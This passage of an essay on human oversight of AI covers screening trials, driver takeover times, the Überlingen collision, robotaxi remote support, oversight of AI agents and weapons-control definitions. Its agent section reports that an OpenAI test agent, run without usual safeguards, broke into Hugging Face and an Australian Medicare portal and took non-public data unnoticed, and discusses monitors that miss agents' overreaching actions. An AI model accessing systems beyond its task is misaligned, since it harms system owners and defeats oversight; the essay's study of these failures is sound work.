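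MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested a version of this with more than 100,000 women. For half of them, software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most of these scans, two read those with the highest scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the first method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the second. It required 44% fewer readings and caused almost no increase in false positives. The trial cannot separate the effect of directing radiologists' attention to risky scans from the effect of the marks. A radiologist also read every scan, so the trial does not show that the software could safely have cleared any by itself.

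People also tend to miss things they rarely see, a different problem that planted test errors address. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An overseer may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, just when they need to do better to meet the break-even rule. Airports deal with this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they spotted them.

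Wolfe's group later found that rarity mainly raises people's threshold and has much less effect on their sensitivity. Planted errors are therefore likely to increase false alarms as well as hits. At an airport, a false alarm usually means a short search of a bag, but in a benefits office it could overturn a right decision. Planted errors will therefore help more there if a doubtful official has to check the evidence before changing a decision. Perhaps more importantly, an executive who plants cases with known answers, both right and wrong, can estimate each overseer's H and F. The office must remove these cases before they affect a real claimant.

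In theory, a second reviewer could help. Suppose two officials with the same rates as before judge each case independently, and the office overturns a decision only if both want to. Together they catch 36% of the errors but overturn only 1% of the right decisions, so the office makes 226 wrong decisions instead of the 1,060 it makes with one official. Requiring a third official to agree as well would reduce the number to about 167, which is fewer than the software makes alone.

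In practice, reviewers are seldom independent, because they see the same recommendation and often know each other's opinion. In a simulated flight experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice and to miss problems the automation had not reported. Gaube and colleagues mapped out a hiring process with two overseers and noted that each might leave the oversight to the other. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a facial recognition match is therefore sensible, but it helps much only if the second person does not know what the first decided.

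Faas and colleagues call the design of the overseer's job an overlooked part of AI oversight. Besides the boredom of passive monitoring, Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets, which can reward overseers for accepting AI outputs quickly. One way to make the job more active is to have people reach their own answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer who chooses software by staff preference may pick a less effective one.

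Training has a more limited effect. In Skitka's crew experiment, people who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many problems that the automation had failed to report.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a regulator's choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. A checklist can confirm that an office has trained its officials and given them an override button. The office in the example would meet both requirements, even though its official raised the number of errors from 200 to 1,060. Planted cases would reveal the problem during ordinary work, so a regulator could ask large offices to report those results instead of running its own experiment.

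## The power to step in: time, tools and authority

An overseer who spots every error planted to test her may still lack the causal power to prevent a real one. The decision letter may already be in the post, or the software may let her record her disagreement but not change the decision.

### From correcting an output to redesigning the system

For Gaube and colleagues, intervention includes everything from correcting one output to redesigning the system. The speeds below are rough and vary with the setting.

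| Intervention | Who can usually use it | How fast | What state it leaves the system in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an output | An overseer or expert user | Seconds to hours | Running, and likely to repeat the error |
| Veto an output | An overseer with permission to block it | Seconds to hours | Running, with this case undecided |
| Take over | A trained operator with working controls | Seconds to minutes | A person does the task |
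| Halt the system | Anyone with access to a stop control | Under a second to minutes | Stopped, which may or may not be safe |
| Escalate | Any overseer or user | Minutes to weeks | Unchanged until someone else acts |
| Withdraw it from use | An executive or regulator | Hours to months | Out of use, so others must do its work |
| Redesign it | The developer, often at a customer's or regulator's request | Days to years | Changed, and in need of new tests |

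The effect of a veto depends on what happens by default. If an official vetoes a decision to stop a family's payments, the payments continue, but if she vetoes a decision to start them, the family gets nothing until somebody decides the case again.

A stop button gives people control only if stopping is safe. A robot arm is usually harmless once it stops moving, but a diabetic patient whose insulin pump stops will soon need insulin from another source. Gaube and colleagues note that in air traffic control, aircraft "cannot be parked or paused". A controller who switches off faulty planning software still has to keep the aircraft apart.

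Companies that run driverless vehicles plan for a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling over at the side of the road. If the vehicle stops in front of a fire engine instead, it creates a new danger.

### Is there enough time?

An intervention has to take effect before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to act includes any delay before the system responds. The time to harm starts at the first sign of trouble the overseer could notice.

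A car driving itself at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), with a driver who needs seven seconds to take over, travels 30 × 7 = 210 metres before the driver does anything. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres, so the driver needs a warning at least 274 metres before an obstacle. If the warning comes at 200 metres, the car hits the obstacle before the driver brakes.

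*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports an experiment in which drivers travelling at 100 km/h got a request to take over seven seconds before they would have reached a crash ahead. They had those seven seconds to respond and then brake or steer around the obstacle. A review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), defines takeover time more narrowly, as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input.

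Takeover times vary widely when there is no emergency. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton that found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres a second would travel 57 metres in the shortest of those times and 771 metres in the longest. Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a phone or similar device. If a designer allows only enough time for the average driver, slower drivers will have too little.

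Wang and Zhou collected data on 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers, who were supervising systems that steer and control speed but require constant attention. In 2,031 of the takeovers they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how long the car would take to hit the other vehicle if neither changed speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

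This shows that a person can be formally in control while the situation is still getting worse. Taking over did not necessarily cause the danger, since drivers often take over because the gap is shrinking, and brakes need time to work. An investigator who asks only who was driving at the moment of a crash may blame a driver who had taken over one second earlier.

Designers can help the person react faster by making warnings clearer, or they can delay the harm. A benefits office that holds each letter for two days gives an official time to find a missing payslip. A car can't delay harm for as long, but it can drive more slowly where its sensors can't detect objects far ahead. If the person still doesn't have enough time, as with the 0.2-second warning before the Tempe crash, someone has to exercise control earlier, for example by deciding where the car may drive.

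### The ironies of automation

People also need the skill to use the time they have. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. A chemical plant operator who once adjusted the plant all day now watches it run and takes over only when something unusual goes wrong. These rare cases demand the most skill, but the operator has had little recent practice even at routine adjustments.

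Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on skills they had learned by running it manually, but their successors would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator.

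There is still little direct evidence that professionals lose skill by using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured this directly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

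A fall of six percentage points in a few months would be alarming, but the study cannot establish that the AI caused it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may have changed for some other reason. Even leaving those possibilities aside, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 points because of chance variation.

The loss of skill matters even if doctors always have the AI, because a doctor who has become worse at finding growths is also less likely to see one that the AI misses. People may not notice that they are losing skills, as Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warned in a 2023 case study of an accounting firm whose staff had lost skills through relying on automation. A hospital could check by testing its doctors on recorded procedures without the AI, which would put no patient at risk.

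### Permission to intervene

An overseer with the time and skill to step in also needs the authority to do so. A button and a formal right to press it are not enough if she suffers consequences for using it.

An official might have to close 30 cases an hour. Approving a recommendation takes her two minutes, but overriding one takes ten because she has to explain it in writing. If she overrides three in an hour, she has time to approve only 15 others and closes 18 cases instead of 30. She is allowed to disagree, but her manager will see that she missed her target. The office still needs her explanations, so it should allow time for them when it sets the target.

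Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a strict policy against retaliating when employees report safety problems, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Someone who halts a system needs similar protection, even if the halt turns out to be unnecessary, because she has to decide before she can be sure. If an overseer keeps stopping the system for no good reason, her employer can retrain her without punishing her for honest mistakes.

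### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

People may also have formal authority but not know whose instructions to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic control centre in Zurich was directing both aircraft, and both carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely.

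Only one controller was working, because his colleague had gone to rest, and the main telephone line was out of order. Forty-four seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he should have given an instruction at least 90 seconds before it.

A few seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. In the transcript published by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, one member of the Tupolev's crew says, "It says 'climb'", and another replies, "He is guiding us down". The Tupolev's crew kept descending, the Boeing's crew also descended, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the conflicting instruction. All 71 people on both aircraft died.

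The Tupolev's crew had working controls and probably enough time, since the Boeing's crew began to respond to TCAS within about two seconds. But they lacked a clear rule about which instruction took priority. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators considered that, under the logic of TCAS, the only correct response was to follow it. But according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. A pilot could reasonably take this to mean that the controller came first.

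In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS instructions priority over a controller's. This was sensible because TCAS coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, but the controller had spoken to only one crew and did not know what TCAS had told them. Human control can therefore still be meaningful when a machine's instruction overrides a person's, provided people set that priority in advance and everyone involved knows the rule.

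### Power in other layers

The controller in Zurich could not hire more staff or rewrite the rules on TCAS, but other people could. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers:

- In real-time oversight, people monitor a system as it works and correct, override or halt it before it does harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing this.
- In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and change the system, the staff's training or the way the organisation works. A designer may notice that the software is becoming less accurate and retrain it.
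- In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use complaints from patients to require the supplier to retrain the software.

People in one layer can make up for a lack of power in another. The radiologist cannot retrain the software, but she can report its mistakes to someone who can. Officials cannot veto letters that a benefits system sends instantly, but a manager can give them time to do so by adding a two-day delay.

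The main weakness of the wider layers is that people in them often act too late to help the first person harmed. Retraining diagnostic software after a wrong diagnosis helps later patients but not the one who was misdiagnosed. If the harm would be severe and nobody could prevent it in real time, people in the wider layers have to act before deployment, by testing the system and keeping it out of situations it cannot handle.

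After the Überlingen collision, the BFU found that managers had for years tolerated leaving one controller alone at night. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the air traffic company, of negligent homicide. Unlike the controller, these managers had power over how the centre operated.

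### Remote support for driverless taxis

Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, employs remote agents to help its cars but gives them very limited power. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents do not watch the cars. When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to an agent, and it can reject the agent's advice. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, Waymo said that the average wait for an answer was "a matter of seconds" and that the agents' job does not include preventing collisions.

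This limit makes sense under the time condition, because someone who is not watching the road and needs several seconds to answer could not prevent most collisions. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student, who had minor injuries. The agent's role began after the impact, so it would be unfair to blame the agent for the collision. The NTSB reports that the agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

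Remote human agents can still cause harm by giving a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and its system sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

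All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. The claim is more plausible when an agent suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in the way. In Austin, the software requested help because it could not reliably interpret the scene, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The agent had real influence over what the car did and could bear some responsibility for using it badly, depending on what the screen showed.

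Remote support can also fail because too many cars need it at once. A power cut in December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's software can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some of the delays added to congestion.

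Queues like this grow quickly. If 700 cars send help requests at once and 70 agents take 20 seconds to answer each one, the first 70 cars wait 20 seconds and the last 70 wait 200. Even if every agent does the job properly, a car may block a junction for more than three minutes. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to move particular cars first. An agent who deals with one car at a time may not see this.

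Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. Waymo's managers were the people with power over the whole fleet. They paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and had the software changed to give cars more information about power cuts.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has enough remote staff. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff intervene, and his report found no federal standard for how much communication delay is safe. California introduced stricter rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them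 access to a manual override. When officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it.

The rules also let the state restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's vehicles may drive. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways after the company's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the regulator considered the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. No remote agent could have imposed such a ban, but the regulator acted only after several cars had entered construction zones where people might have been working.

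## AI agents: responsibility for work no one can watch step by step

A radiologist who oversees diagnostic software has one result to judge for each patient. Someone overseeing an AI agent may see only the initial request and the final report, and none of the hundreds of actions in between, such as searching records, changing files and sending messages.

Suppose a benefits agency runs 200 agents, and each takes 50 actions a day that could affect a claimant, such as changing an address or sending a letter. Reviewing all 10,000 actions for two minutes each would take about 333 hours. The agency would need about 42 people doing nothing else for eight hours a day.

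Those 42 people might also make things worse. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, and stopping a right action does as much harm as allowing a wrong one, then by the break-even rule reviewers help only if they are more than 999 times as likely to stop a wrong action as a right one.

Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without a mistake, if its mistakes are independent. Agents correct some of their own mistakes, but they can also spend hours building on one.

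Some harm is visible only when an agent's actions are viewed together. In July 2026 it emerged that, during a test, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* argued that evaluators must examine an agent's full sequence of actions, because the danger in that case developed over several steps and no single output would have revealed it.

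### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers were among the first people to use agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers by video in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All but one used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, partly because developers at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The findings come from the developers' own accounts, since the researchers did not watch them work.

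Developers did much of the oversight before the agent started. Some maintained a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One began doing this after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one.

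Hardly any of the developers watched the agent work. They glanced at its log or became suspicious when it took unusually long. Those who noticed a problem could not always steer the agent back on course, and one had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers mostly described checking the finished code. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly what it did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. When developers asked the agent to fix something, they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts.

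To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

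Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for tests, if a person has thought hard about what the tests should cover. It is less convincing if the agent also writes the tests, because it can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people trust the agent most where they are least able to notice a mistake. Some developers felt safer when two different agents agreed, but both may make the same mistake.

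The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Agents have since worked for longer without a break. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

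New users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. But people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it.

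In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this does not show that users were careless. An employer could test whether its own staff are careless by planting some requests that nobody should approve.

### Control without approving every step

An organisation can keep some control over its agents in four main ways, and most organisations will need more than one. Each way makes different people responsible, and those people need to understand different things before the agents start.

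| Method | Who is responsible | What they must understand beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | The executive who authorises the agents | What an agent could do by combining its permissions |
| Approval of irreversible actions only | The overseer for each approval, and the executive for the list of actions that need one | What each action will cause, and which effects nobody can undo |
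| Automated monitoring with alerts | The executive for the choice of monitor, and the overseer on duty for the response | What the monitor misses, and how fast someone can respond |
| Sampling and later audit | The head of audit for finding patterns, and the executive for acting on them | How rare an error the sample can find, and whether the logs are complete |

Limiting an agent's permissions is a more reliable control than giving it instructions. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents sometimes ignored what they had asked for. But an agent whose account has no access to the payment system cannot easily stop a family's payments, even if it ignores its instructions. The executive has to consider permissions together, because permission to change addresses and permission to send letters may each look harmless, but an agent with both could send a claimant's medical details to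 a stranger.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions greatly reduces the work. If 2% of the agency's 10,000 actions are irreversible, about four reviewers, a tenth of the original staff, could spend ten minutes on each action, five times as long as before. Anthropic estimated in its usage report that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer platform were irreversible, though an agency that sends many letters would probably have a higher share.

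Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. If a family's payments stop on the day rent is due, the family may already be in trouble with its landlord by the time an official restarts them the next morning. A database engineer might still call that decision reversible, so the executive needs advice from people who know how claimants live.

Automated monitoring uses software, often another AI model, to check agents' actions and alert a person. In March 2026 Anthropic tested a check of this kind on Claude Code. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. If the benefits agency's monitor performed equally well, and ten of the day's 10,000 actions were seriously wrong, it would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 40 others. One person could review these 48 alerts in a working day, at ten minutes each.

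An alert is little use if the letter has already gone out, so the software should hold a flagged action until someone responds. The executive also needs to know what evidence the monitor uses, because a monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning can miss whatever the agent leaves out.

Sampling takes less time than checking every action, but it finds fewer errors. An auditor who checks 200 random actions a day for two minutes each needs less than seven hours. If the agents make ten serious errors in 10,000 actions a day, the auditor's chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% in a day and 63% over five days. In those five days the agents will make 50 serious errors, and the auditor can expect to see one of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an error is common, but it does little to protect a particular claimant.

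Permissions deserve the most care of the four, because they can work even when nobody notices a problem. They also depend most on foresight. An executive who does not know what the agents could do with their access cannot set sensible limits, and it would be hard to blame an overseer for harm that those limits allowed.

### When agents run a whole public service

Some writers think human review no longer preserves accountability once agents coordinate entire functions of government. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that buys a single platform to manage traffic, energy, refuse collection, policing and budgets. After early successes, the city lets the platform set its own intermediate goals.

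Investment gradually shifts to neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrol more in areas with more recorded crime, so they record more crime there, and the platform sends still more patrols. Nothing has malfunctioned, and every decision looks reasonable by the goals the city set. An official who reviews patrol schedules one at a time would find nothing to reject. Nobody can fully explain how the platform balanced those goals.

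Santoro uses "oversight fallacy" to mean attaching accountability to visible results when the important choices came earlier. Residents complain to the politicians they elected, but the city fixed the platform's priorities when it designed and authorised the platform.

Santoro argues that responsibility moves to the people who authorise such a system and set its limits. They should decide in advance which goals it may pursue, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and what results should make the city pause or retrain it. Legislatures would set minimum rules, city leaders would apply them to each use, and suppliers would have to show that their systems comply with the rules before winning a contract.

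Discretion also moved to the designers at the Dutch student grants agency, but people could read their rules. A city council that tells a platform to balance cost against equal treatment may not know what it has agreed to until it sees the results.

Once the council has figures showing where the money and patrols went, it knows enough to be responsible for letting the platform continue. Matthias could object that the responsibility gap has simply moved, because the councillors cannot predict what the platform will do any better than a reviewer can. That objection is strong on the first day but weakens each month as the figures accumulate. The council therefore needs someone to produce the figures and a fixed date on which it must vote.

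Santoro also spreads responsibility among legislators, city leaders, agencies and suppliers, which could recreate the problem of many hands. The city could reduce this risk by recording the name of the person responsible for each limit.

The argument also applies more to some systems than to others. Santoro's real examples include the child welfare software in Allegheny County, where staff judge one family at a time and have caught some of the software's errors. Human review is much less useful when the harm is a pattern across a whole city.

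### Whom official guidance names

Governments have begun to tell organisations who should be responsible for AI agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, and divide responsibilities clearly among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff, users and outside suppliers. It also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, that organisations regularly check that this oversight works, and that each agent have an identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

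The last recommendation makes it easier to trace an action, but the trace may lead to a department rather than a person. If an agent answers to another agent, somebody has to follow the chain until it reaches a human.

Australia's guidance is simpler. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for defending against attacks by people using AI and for the organisation's own use of it. That executive would still need named overseers who report to them. Neither document is binding law.

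### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

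Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the breach at the time. The company found it only when it reviewed past training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, published a notice about that incident and the risks of agents. The government did not know then that an agent had entered an Australian system five weeks earlier.

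Services Australia, which runs the website, needed to know first so that it could secure the site and find out what the agent had taken. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

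The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of it and at least 29 more to tell the agency, and another nine days passed inside the government. The first delay was a failure of monitoring, but the second was a decision by people, and no AI system made it harder to say who was responsible for it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), the company also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up an Australian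 taskforce.

OpenAI then answered to a parliamentary committee. Altman declined to appear at its hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said the company had learned it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner".

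According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The committee could question the company only because it had chosen to disclose the breach. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

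The hearing covered the first two phases of accountability, information and explanation, but only for the company as a whole. A chief strategy officer does not normally decide what an agent may access during a test. A fuller account would identify who approved running this agent without the usual safeguards, what they knew about the risk, and who was supposed to be watching it.

People at OpenAI are responsible for leaving the agent able to reach real websites and for having no monitoring that would have revealed the breach within hours. OpenAI might reply that it tests unreleased models to discover what they do, so nobody could have known that this one would break into this website. That may excuse people for failing to predict the target, but a company has stronger reasons to test a model behind tight limits when it knows less about the model's behaviour.

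Late audits can also be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for older incidents, using AI models for much of the review. Kwon told the committee that the company would review its agents' tests back to November 2025, notify affected organisations immediately and monitor the training of new models more closely.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also examined the government's own conduct. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for this new kind of incident, so officials did not consider the wider implications early enough. Ministers had meanwhile ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer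 systems, as CNA reported in *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

Consequences have come more slowly than explanations. PM&C recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents by a deadline. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee they would welcome such a requirement. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this acceptance created no duty to report and set no start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

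The review also raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). An offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct would suit agents better than one that requires proof that someone intended the breach. Prosecutors could ask what limits the company had set, whether anyone was monitoring the agent and how quickly the company acted on what it found. The penalty would still fall on the company, so a law meant to make particular people answerable would also have to require a record of who made those decisions.

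## Weapons: how states have tried to define human control

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to exercise most of their control beforehand, as does someone who sets an AI agent to work. Governments have argued in Geneva for more than ten years about what that control must include. The wording they choose could determine whether an army may send out a drone to find and destroy tanks that nobody has seen.

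### Three formulas

Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, call for "meaningful human control", but they do not all mean the same thing. The 2013 version from the campaign group Article 36 required a person to start each attack. Since 2021 the ICRC has instead proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, for a limited time and in a limited area without civilians. Someone would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

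The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, on the grounds that using them in almost any realistic battle would probably break the law, for example by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier's legal status can change faster than a tank's, because he stops being a lawful target the moment he surrenders.

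The US Department of Defense instead requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", under the January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that nobody has to control the weapon by hand. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch it. The directive also requires the weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

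The reviews make it possible to find out who approved a weapon. The weakness of the American formula is that the department that wants the weapon also decides how much human judgment is appropriate.

The Geneva drafts combined words from both sides into "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

| Formula | Must a person approve each attack? | Could a drone search a wide area for any tank? | What does it ban outright? |
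|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control (Article 36, 2013) | Yes | No | Attacks that no person has started |
| Meaningful human control (ICRC) | No | Only with tight limits on time and area, and no civilians there | Weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | No | Yes, after review | No particular kind of autonomous weapon |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (Geneva draft, December 2025) | No | Only within a defined perimeter | Weapons that nobody could use lawfully |

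Article 36 itself came to see the choice of phrase as secondary. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the organisation's view that either "meaningful" or "context-appropriate" control would be an "overarching shorthand" that more specific obligations would have to spell out.

### The Geneva text, measure by measure

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on a list of elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the December 2025 draft. The group adopted its final, non-binding report on 4 September 2026, after several states insisted on late changes.

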